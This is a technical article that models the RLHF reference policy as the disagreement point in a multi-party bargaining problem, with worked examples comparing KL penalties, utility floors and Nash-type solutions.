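# The reference policy as a disagreement point when a language model serves several parties

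## Background: training toward a reward, and the bargaining problem

In language model training, the reference policy is a fixed model, usually an earlier version of the one being trained, and the training objective penalizes departures from it. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the list of payoffs that the parties receive if they fail to agree. When one language model has to serve several parties who want different things from it, each party gains or loses relative to the reference policy, which starts to resemble the status quo in a negotiation. On this reading, the choice of a reference policy, which developers make on engineering grounds, also affects what each party gets.

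### Policies and learned rewards

A language model responds to prompts with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Formally, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ for each prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, such a distribution is called a *policy*. To build a policy, developers usually pretrain a base model to predict large amounts of text, fine-tune it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on people's judgements of its output.

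Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual form of this last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. From many such picks developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The link between picks and scores is most often the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which

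$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}},\qquad h=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The probability that a response is picked depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response is picked half the time. A response that leads by 1 is picked 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by 2 is picked 88 percent of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

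Comparisons therefore do not fix the zero of the reward scale. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices between responses and lead to the same trained policy. An average reward of 3 is thus meaningful only relative to another policy's average. If every response to a prompt scores 5 points more, the average reward of every policy rises equally, so a party's *gain over the reference*, its expected reward under the trained policy minus its expected reward under the reference policy, does not change.

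It also matters whose choices go into the data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that when they themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A single reward model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared preference. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead assume a population whose members assign different rewards to the same response, and show that a policy's expected score depends on that population only through the average reward. Averaging already weighs people against each other. Giving each party $i$ its own reward function $r_i$ keeps their preferences separate.

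### The KL penalty and its exact solution

The cost of moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in most cases the supervised fine-tuned model, is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

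and the objective averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference seldom gives. Suppose the reference splits evenly between two responses. A policy that gives the first one nine times in ten lies at a divergence of 0.37, and a policy that always gives it lies at 0.69. If the trained policy ever gives a response to which the reference assigns probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

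Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departure. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective for a given prompt into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

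So the trained policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in the reward. If the reference gives a plain answer 80 percent of the time and a detailed one 20 percent, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, the detailed answer's probability rises to 40 percent at $\beta=1$, 65 percent at $\beta=0.5$ and 93 percent at $\beta=0.25$. The reference still matters, because a response that starts a thousand times less likely than another needs a reward about $6.9\beta$ higher to become equally likely.

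*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalising divergence is equivalent to maximising reward under a fixed divergence budget, so varying $\beta$ traces out the best reward attainable at each budget. It also shows that this solution's expected reward exceeds the reference's by exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example with $\beta=1$, expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.405, and the two divergences are 0.109 and 0.095. Since divergences are never negative, a party whose own reward is the training target cannot end up below the reference, but a party whose reward differs from the target might.

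### Why developers use the penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL term. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeats the first two reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) uses the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and applies it at every token (word fragment). A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the reference as carrying fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable.

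Over-optimisation arises because a reward model learns from responses that resemble the reference policy's output, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Training a policy for high scores will push it toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this by using one "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth and training policies against a weaker proxy. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large the divergence budget should be for a given number of comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the shortfall from training on a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$, so a weak penalty is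 dangerous when the reward model is poor.

The effect of the penalty itself is less clear. In the 2022 experiments, it did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, recommends different penalty strengths for different domains and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Wang and colleagues omit the explicit penalty and correct the reward signal instead. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. Training without the explicit penalty still starts from the earlier model, but that model no longer appears in the objective.

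These reasons justify staying near *some* competent model, but none of them concerns fairness, that is, whether the supervised fine-tuned model treats different groups acceptably. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI decision support, accurately calls the reference "vendor-defined", since whoever supplies the model chooses the reference.

### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented each possible agreement between two people as a point whose coordinates are the utilities it gives them. These points form the *feasible set*. The *disagreement point* $d$ is the pair of utilities they get if they don't cooperate. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the European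 Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays in force and the country stays outside the Union.

The standard theory assumes that the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that the parties can agree on a lottery between two agreements. The set must contain $d$ and at least one point better than $d$ for every party, since otherwise there is nothing to negotiate.

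An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other feasible outcome improves one party's position without worsening another's. It is *individually rational* if no party ends below its disagreement utility. Kıbrıs derives the second condition from a power that the model gives each party: agreement takes everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about $d$ by refusing. The *ideal point* $b$ lists the best utility each party could reach among individually rational outcomes. It is usually not feasible, because the parties cannot all have their favourite at once. (In a variant, $b$ ranges over all feasible outcomes.)

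A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point from every such problem. The three most relevant here select only from individually rational outcomes.

| Solution | What it maximises | Condition that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $\prod_i (u_i-d_i)$ | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $\min_i \dfrac{u_i-d_i}{b_i-d_i}$ | individual monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | $\min_i (u_i-d_i)$ | strong monotonicity |

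Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. Parties in symmetric positions must receive equal utilities. Changing the units of one party's utility must not change which outcome the rule selects (*scale invariance*). If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the selected outcome, the rule must still select it (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). Roth later showed that the same rule follows if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that every party end strictly above the status quo.

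Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's first three conditions and replaced the fourth with *monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows but the other party's best attainable payoff stays the same. These four conditions also single out one rule.

For example, suppose Anna and Ben have 100 dollars to divide, get nothing if they disagree, and value each dollar equally. All three rules give them 50 dollars each. If a regulation then caps Ben's share at 50 dollars, the Nash solution stays at 50-50, because the cap removes only divisions that the rule had not chosen. But the cap also halves Ben's best possible outcome, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 67 dollars for Anna and 33 for Ben, which gives each of them two thirds of their maximum.

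Nash's rule has an awkward case of its own. Suppose the options are 100 dollars for Anna alone, 100 for Ben alone, or 75 each, along with lotteries among them. Every rule selects 75 each. If a new option offers 100 for Anna and 70 for Ben, the Nash product rises from 5,625 to 7,000 and the Nash solution moves to that option. Ben loses 5 dollars because he and Anna have more options than before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery between the new option and 100 for Ben alone, worth about 77 dollars to each.

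The egalitarian rule goes further, because no party ever loses under it when the feasible set grows. But its outcome depends on the units of utility. If we record Ben's utility in cents and Anna's in dollars, equal recorded gains give Anna 99 dollars and Ben 1, while the other two solutions do not change. The egalitarian rule therefore makes sense only if the parties' units of utility are comparable.

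All three rules depend on the disagreement point. In the plain division of 100 dollars, if Anna has an outside offer worth 20 dollars should the talks fail, each rule gives her 60 and Ben 40, because she gets 20 to match her offer and they split the remaining 80 equally. Every dollar added to Anna's fallback moves fifty cents from Ben to Anna. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, does not depend on $d$, and Kıbrıs notes that it can leave a party below its disagreement utility.

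### The reference policy as the status quo

In bargaining terms, the parties are the players, and party $i$'s utility from a policy is its expected reward, $u_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i(x,y)]$. The disagreement point is the list of expected rewards under the reference policy, $d_i=u_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The feasible set contains every list of expected rewards that some permitted policy achieves. The developer may permit all policies or only those within a KL budget.

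Training toward a reward fits the formal bargaining problem well. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so a coin toss between two policies gives each party the average of its two rewards, and the feasible set is convex. It remains convex under a KL budget, because the policies within the budget also form a convex set. The reference is a permitted policy, so $d$ is in the feasible set. All three solutions depend only on gains over $d$, which are exactly what comparison data can determine. However, the argument treats the probabilities as freely adjustable for each prompt, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, as Wang and colleagues point out. Also, if the reference is already Pareto optimal for the parties, no bargain can improve on it for everyone.

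The bargaining interpretation fits model training less closely than the mathematics does. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to describe what negotiators will do and using it to prescribe an outcome, as an arbitrator might. Only the prescriptive use suits model training, because the affected groups do not negotiate and the developer computes the outcome. A group also cannot restore the reference policy by refusing to agree, so treating that policy as the status quo needs a separate justification.

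*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that serves as a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, comes close to supplying the missing link. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent that acts and collects rewards.) The monograph defines the disagreement point as the return each agent obtains if cooperation fails, a fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". It describes the choice among the three solutions as a choice of axiom, not of optimiser. For example, suppose two agents divide one unit. The first values its share $x$ at $x$, and the second, who is risk averse, values its share $y$ at $\sqrt{y}$. The Nash solution gives the first agent 0.667 of the unit, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.618. The monograph wrongly lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as not scale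 invariant, when scale invariance is one of the conditions that characterise it. Doubling a party's utility doubles both its gain and its largest possible gain, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Garrido-Merchán also grades correspondences between the fields as definitional identities, exact reductions or mere structural analogies. By that standard, computing a bargaining solution over expected rewards is an ordinary use of the definitions, but calling the reference policy "what happens if the parties disagree" is an analogy, because nothing in training corresponds to the disagreement.

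No single paper appears to set out this whole reading for language models, so it has to be assembled from several literatures. The closed-form solution and the axiomatic results are theorems, but identifying $d$ with the reference policy is a modelling choice that connects them. Related work offers partial precedents. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward for each party and combines them by a Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian criterion. The statistical guarantees have the same rate for all three, so the choice among them is a social one. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), a method for training on several loss functions at once, first finds a competitive equilibrium among the objectives. It then uses that point as both the disagreement point and the fixed anchor for the rest of training, the same two roles that the reference policy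 has here, though not in a language model. In fair machine learning, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measures each group's improvement from a baseline predictor and arrives at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has so far used the reference policy differently. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training must stay within a set KL distance of the reference policy, and the benchmark is the policy with the highest total welfare within that distance. This limit alone does not guarantee any party at least the welfare it had under the reference policy.

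## Derivation: how a KL penalty and a weighted sum treat each party

### Two parties, three responses

Suppose two parties share one model, and a prompt has three possible responses. Response A suits party 1, response C suits party 2, and B is a compromise. Party 1's rewards for A, B and C are (1, 0.7, 0), and party 2's are (0, 0.7, 1). The reference policy gives A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. Party 1's expected reward under the reference is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74, and party 2's is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.34, so the disagreement point is (0.74, 0.34).

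The developer gives each party a weight of one half, so the weighted sum is $s=(0.5,\,0.7,\,0.5)$. In the closed-form solution, this reward multiplies the odds of B against either A or C by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The odds of A against C stay at three to one because A and C have the same weighted sum.

| β | A | B | C | Party 1 | Party 2 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.740 | 0.340 | 0 |
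| 1 | 0.575 | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.738 | 0.355 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.405 | 0.149 | 0.730 | 0.432 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.649 | 0.088 | 0.718 | 0.542 | 0.474 |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.932 | 0.017 | 0.703 | 0.669 | 1.266 |
| near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.609 |

Party 1 loses in every row below the first, and no value of β between the rows would help it. Let $q$ be the probability of B. Since A and C keep their ratio, they have probabilities $0.75(1-q)$ and $0.25(1-q)$, and the two expected rewards are

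$$u_1=0.75-0.05\,q,\qquad u_2=0.25+0.45\,q.$$

Training toward $s$ always raises $q$ above 0.2. Party 2 then gains nine times as much as party 1 loses. A strong penalty makes party 1's loss small, but only an infinite penalty, which would prevent any training, removes it.

Switching to best-of-n sampling does not help either. This method draws $n$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. With $n=4$ and the same weighted sum, it returns B whenever at least one of the four draws is B, which happens 59 percent of the time. Party 1 gets 0.720 and party 2 gets 0.516.

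### The weighted total of gains

Several published results about a single reward carry over to many parties once the weighted sum $s=\sum_i w_i r_i$ takes the place of that reward. The simplest concerns the total. The reference policy is itself a candidate in the optimisation, and it pays no penalty, so the optimal policy must do at least as well. Writing $g_i$ for party $i$'s gain over the reference, this means

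$$\sum_i w_i\,g_i\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;0.$$

An identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes this exact by equating the gain in the trained reward with β times the sum of the two KL divergences. At β = 0.1, party 1 loses 0.022 and party 2 gains 0.202. With a weight of one half on each party, the trained reward rises by 0.090, which is 0.1 × (0.474 + 0.423).

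So if the policy moves away from the reference at all, at least one party with a positive weight gains. The inequality does not determine which party that is, or how many others lose. With a hundred equally weighted parties, ninety-nine could each lose 0.01 if the last one gained more than 0.99. The guarantee assumes that training finds a policy at least as good as the reference on the penalised objective. Real algorithms fall short of the optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely, PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization all ended well below the best reward attainable at their divergence from the reference, while best-of-n sampling came close to it.

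Losses of this kind also appear with real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate utility function for each of 2,387 annotators who had compared language model responses. Under the policy with the highest total welfare, some annotators would be worse off than if a coin toss had picked between the responses. The same was true under ordinary pooled training on human feedback. Because the baseline is a coin toss, the study does not measure how often people would be worse off than under a supervised fine-tuned model. It also assumes that utility is linear in 15 features of a response.

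### Which party gains: the covariance formula

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derived the gain in one reward when training targets another. They wanted to study flawed reward models, but a party in a group is in much the same position, since training targets the group's sum and the party cares about its own reward. For one prompt, its gain is

$$g_i=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(r_i,\;\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{s/\beta}]}\right),$$

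where the subscript means that the covariance is taken over responses drawn from the reference policy. When β is large, $e^{s/\beta}$ is close to $1+s/\beta$, and the formula reduces to

$$g_i\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_i,s)\;=\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_i,r_j).$$

A party gains from light training if the responses it likes better than the reference's average also tend to score above average on the weighted sum, and loses if they tend to score below average.

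In the example, party 1's reward has a variance of 0.1504 under the reference, party 2's has a variance of 0.1824, and their covariance is −0.1536. The covariance of party 1's reward with $s$ is +0.0752 from party 1's half of the sum and −0.0768 from party 2's half, which nearly cancel to leave −0.0016. For party 2, the same calculation gives 0.0912 − 0.0768 = +0.0144. At β = 1, the approximation predicts changes of −0.0016 and +0.0144, and the exact values are −0.0017 and +0.0153. At β = 0.1, the predicted signs are still correct, but the approximation underestimates the size of both changes by about 30 percent.

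Doubling a party's rewards has exactly the same effect on the trained policy as doubling its weight. So when two parties want nearly opposite things and have equal weights, the one whose rewards vary less across the reference's usual output tends to lose, even if its interests matter just as much. A fitted Bradley-Terry reward has a wider spread when the labellers choose more consistently, so a party can have more influence just because its members agree with one another or answer carefully.

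Small changes in the weights matter a good deal here. With weights of 0.52 on party 1 and 0.48 on party 2, both parties have positive covariance with the sum. Both gain at β = 1, where they receive (0.744, 0.349), and at β = 0.1, where they receive (0.744, 0.505). But at β = 0.05 the outcome is (0.715, 0.651), which leaves party 1 below the reference. The approximation describes the first steps away from the reference, and the sign of a party's gain can change further on.

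No fixed pair of weights protects both parties at every β in this example. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest weighted sum. Response A leaves party 2 with nothing, B leaves party 1 below 0.74, and C leaves party 1 with nothing. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make A and B tie, but the trained policy then keeps the reference's three-to-one odds between them, so party 2 receives only 0.175.

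The covariance formula needs only responses from the reference policy and their scores, so a developer can estimate each party's gain before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested such an estimate using the same reward for training and evaluation. It usually settled within a thousand responses per prompt, though more slowly for small β. Their printed estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, which makes no difference when the rewards are the same, but estimating a party's own gain requires the corrected version. A party's gain over many prompts is the average of its gains on each, so it can be positive even if the party does worse on some prompts.

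### How much a party can lose

A different kind of guarantee comes from *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result that limits how much probability can shift between two distributions at a given KL divergence. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Moving that much probability from a party's best response to its worst costs at most the range $R_i$ of its rewards times the amount moved. Hence

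$$|g_i|\;\le\;R_i\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the inequality to limit how much training can improve a bounded reward. The same limit applies to losses, because reversing the sign of a reward does not change its range. The inequality holds for any policy, regardless of the weights or how the developer trained it.

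This bound covers every party at once, unlike the covariance formula, but it is weak. At β = 1 it allows party 1 to lose up to 0.042, but the actual loss is 0.002. At β = 0.1 it allows a loss of 0.487, but the actual loss is 0.022. Near β = 0 it allows a loss of 0.897, which is more than the 0.74 that party 1 has.

The bound is loose mostly because it has to cover every policy at that distance. Another policy with the same divergence of 0.474 would reduce party 1's expected reward by 0.42, close to the maximum that the inequality allows. Party 1's loss in the table is therefore small because B is nearly as good for party 1 as the mixture of A and C that it replaces, and the penalty itself contributes little.

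Mroueh adds that the assumption of bounded rewards is unrealistic, since most reward models end in a linear layer with unbounded output. If the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, a similar bound of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ applies. These bounds may not usefully protect a party whose reward has rare but very low values.

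A developer can also bound the loss directly from β, without knowing the divergence in advance. The derivative of a party's expected reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance of its reward with $s$ under the current policy. A covariance is at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges in absolute value, so $|g_i|\le R_iR_s/(4\beta)$, where $R_s$ is the range of the weighted sum. In the example this bound is $0.05/\beta$. To guarantee party 1 a loss of at most 0.01 with this bound, a developer would have to set β to 5, and party 2 would then gain only 0.003.

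### What β controls

A KL budget selects the same policies as a KL penalty of matching strength. In the example, a budget of 0.474 selects the same policy as β = 0.1, and a budget of 0.109 selects the same policy as β = 0.2. A budget above 1.609 has no effect, because the policy that always gives B is within it.

For given weights, a fixed β and a fixed KL budget select from the same family of policies, but they respond differently when the rewards change. If both parties' rewards double, a fixed β lets the policy move further from the reference, while a fixed budget keeps the distance the same and raises the implied β.

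Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, described this family in a useful way. Take the reference and one trained policy $\pi_\beta$. Every other strength of the penalty then gives a geometric mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)^{\,\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, combining the reference with the β = 0.1 policy in the table gives the β = 0.2 policy. Liu and colleagues applied an approximation of this formula one token at a time to adjust the strength of alignment while a model generates text. They asked Zephyr-7B, an open model, how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda=0$ it gave instructions, at $\lambda=1$ it advised against the crime, and at $\lambda=10$ its warnings began to lose coherence.

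Changing λ or β therefore only moves the outcome along a path that the rewards and weights have already fixed. In the example, the path is a straight line from (0.74, 0.34) to (0.70, 0.70), and party 1 is worse off at every point after the start. To find a better outcome for party 1, the developer has to leave that path by changing the weights or adding a constraint.

If we know only how far a policy has moved from the reference, we can infer very little about who benefits. Among all policies within a divergence of 0.474 from the reference, party 1's expected reward ranges from 0.318 to 0.998.

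### The reference policy as one more voice

The closed form suggests describing the reference policy as one of two distributions being combined, rather than as a status quo, even though the KL term penalizes every departure from it. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback performs *logarithmic opinion pooling*, which combines several probability distributions into one by taking a weighted geometric average. The pool consists of the reference policy, with weight 1, and the distribution proportional to $e^{r}$, with weight $1/\beta$.

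With several parties, the second distribution splits into one for each:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(e^{r_i(x,y)}\right)^{w_i/\beta}.$$

The reference policy now has the same formal role as a party. If the parties' weights add up to one, the reference policy's share of the total exponent is $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is one half at β = 1 and one eleventh at β = 0.1. In the original objective, the KL penalty is equivalent to adding a party whose reward for a response is $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, plus a bonus for varied output.

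In the example, this extra reward is $\beta\log 3$ higher for A than for B, while the parties' weighted sum is 0.2 higher for B than for A. These differences cancel at β = 0.182. A remains the most likely response above that value, and B becomes the most likely below it. The weighted sum is the same for A and C, so their relative probability depends only on the reference, and A stays three times as likely as C at every β.

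Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this influence as a defect. They show that any bias in the reference passes into the trained model even if the reward model is perfect. Replacing KL with another divergence of the same general type does not remove the problem. If the reference gives one of the two responses all the probability, so does the trained model, which they call *preference collapse*. When they drew pairs of responses at random from Llama-2-7B, the reference's preference was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They think differences in length may be part of the cause, since longer responses usually have far lower probability.

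Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the trained policy reproduces the reward model's preferences. Applied to the example's weighted sum, it would give B 38 percent of the time and A and C 31 percent each. Each party would then receive 0.576. This result is even-handed, but party 1 loses a further 0.14 or so compared with the KL-trained policy at β = 0.1. The bias they see in the reference is, for party 1, part of what it already had. The pure version of the remedy also made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce barely readable text, so they brought the reference back to mark which responses count as natural language.

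The reference's exponent depends on which policies it is combined with. Liu and colleagues write the same trained policy as a combination of the policies that each party would get by training alone at the same β. The reference then has exponent $1-\sum_i w_i$, which is zero when the weights add up to one, but it still affects the result because each party's own policy contains it. Statements such as "the reference has one eleventh of the weight" are therefore true only for one way of writing the formula.

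GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, pools differently. Vojnovic and Yun show that its penalty behaves like the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and that it rescales rewards by their spread within each group of sampled responses. With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so B's lead of 0.2 in the weighted sum would count as much as a lead of 2. The example's figures are for the standard objective, and would apply to GRPO only with the ordinary KL penalty and without the rescaling.

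### A floor under each party's utility

When the reference policy is the disagreement point, individual rationality requires $u_i\ge d_i$ for every party, which puts a floor under each party's expected reward. Party 1 must receive at least 0.74 however much party 2 stands to gain, and this floor does not depend on β. By contrast, the pool is a compromise between probabilities of responses, so a large enough reward can outweigh any positive probability in the reference, and the reference's influence shrinks as β falls.

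The KL penalty completely rules out only the responses that the reference never gives. This protects a party from any that would harm it, but also prevents the party from getting any that it wants.

A developer can add a floor as a constraint. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise one group's reward minus a KL penalty, while requiring a protected group's expected reward to stay above a set minimum. The solution keeps the exponential form and the same β, but adds $\lambda$ times the protected group's reward to the reward being maximised. If the protected group reaches its minimum without this term, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, a search raises $\lambda$ until the group just reaches the minimum. The search works because the group's expected reward never falls as $\lambda$ rises. Its rate of increase is the variance of the group's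 reward under the current policy, divided by β.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result without a KL term. A welfare floor again acts as extra weight only on those who would otherwise fall below it. When they imposed floors on the 2,387 annotators, average welfare fell, and it fell further as the floors rose. A small number of annotators whose floors were binding accounted for the drop.

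In the example, suppose the developer keeps the equal weights but requires party 1 to receive at least 0.74. At β = 0.1, this takes an extra weight of 0.036 on party 1's reward, and the outcome moves from (0.718, 0.542) to (0.740, 0.517). Party 2 loses 0.025 but still gains 0.177 over the reference. At β = 1, the extra weight is 0.012. As β approaches zero, the extra weight rises to 0.667 and the outcome approaches (0.740, 0.607), a mixture of about 13 percent A and 87 percent B. Because the extra weight depends on β, a developer who changes β has to recompute it.

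Latham and Moharrami note that a floor set relative to the reference also avoids the need for a fixed zero on the reward scale, which an absolute minimum requires. In their experiment, they used a dataset of about 74,000 training comparisons labelled for safety and helpfulness. They maximised the safety score while requiring helpfulness to cover 70 percent of the distance from the reference's score to the best available. The safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, and helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the required −0.647. The two scores stand for two criteria, not two groups of people, and each prompt had only two candidate responses. The experiment therefore shows that the method can meet a target on learned scores, but not whether a real group would be satisfied. Their guarantee also applies to an average over prompts, so a protected group could still do worse on particular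 ones.

A plain KL limit can replace such a floor in two situations. In the first, the parties' interests are close enough that every party's reward has a positive covariance with the weighted sum all along the path, so no party needs the floor. In the second, the KL budget is so small that the Pinsker bound is below the loss the parties would tolerate, but the same bound then limits every party's gain. The example at β = 5 falls in the second situation, with party 1 losing almost nothing and party 2 gaining 0.003. With an explicit floor at β = 0.1, party 1 loses nothing and party 2 gains about sixty times as much.

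## Derivation: bargaining solutions measured from the reference policy

### The three solutions in the example

A floor under each party's reward prevents losses, but it does not decide how the parties share the gains. A bargaining solution does both. In the example with responses A, B and C, the disagreement point is (0.74, 0.34). The Pareto optimal outcomes lie on two straight segments, one from A at (1, 0) to B at (0.7, 0.7) and the other from B to C at (0, 1). No outcome on the second segment gives party 1 more than 0.70, so a bargain that leaves nobody below the reference has to mix A and B. If the policy gives A with probability $a$ and B the rest of the time, the gains over the reference are

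$$g_1=0.3a-0.04,\qquad g_2=0.36-0.7a.$$

Both gains are nonnegative when $a$ is between 0.133 and 0.514. The Nash solution maximises $g_1g_2$, which peaks halfway between those limits, at $a=0.324$. The egalitarian solution makes the two gains equal, at $a=0.4$.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on how we define the ideal point. If we consider only outcomes that leave neither party below the reference, party 1 can gain at most 0.114 and party 2 at most 0.267. The solution then gives each party half of its maximum gain, which is the Nash outcome again. If we instead define each party's ideal as its favourite response, regardless of the effect on the other party, the ideal point is (1, 1) and the maximum gains are 0.26 and 0.66. Each party then gets 21 percent of its maximum gain, and the outcome moves slightly toward party 2.

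| Rule | Share of A | Party 1 | Party 2 | Gains over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 32% | 0.797 | 0.473 | +0.057, +0.133 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, restricted ideals | 32% | 0.797 | 0.473 | +0.057, +0.133 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, unrestricted ideals | 32% | 0.795 | 0.479 | +0.055, +0.139 |
| Egalitarian | 40% | 0.820 | 0.420 | +0.080, +0.080 |
| Equal sum, raw worst-off, raw product | 0% | 0.700 | 0.700 | −0.040, +0.360 |

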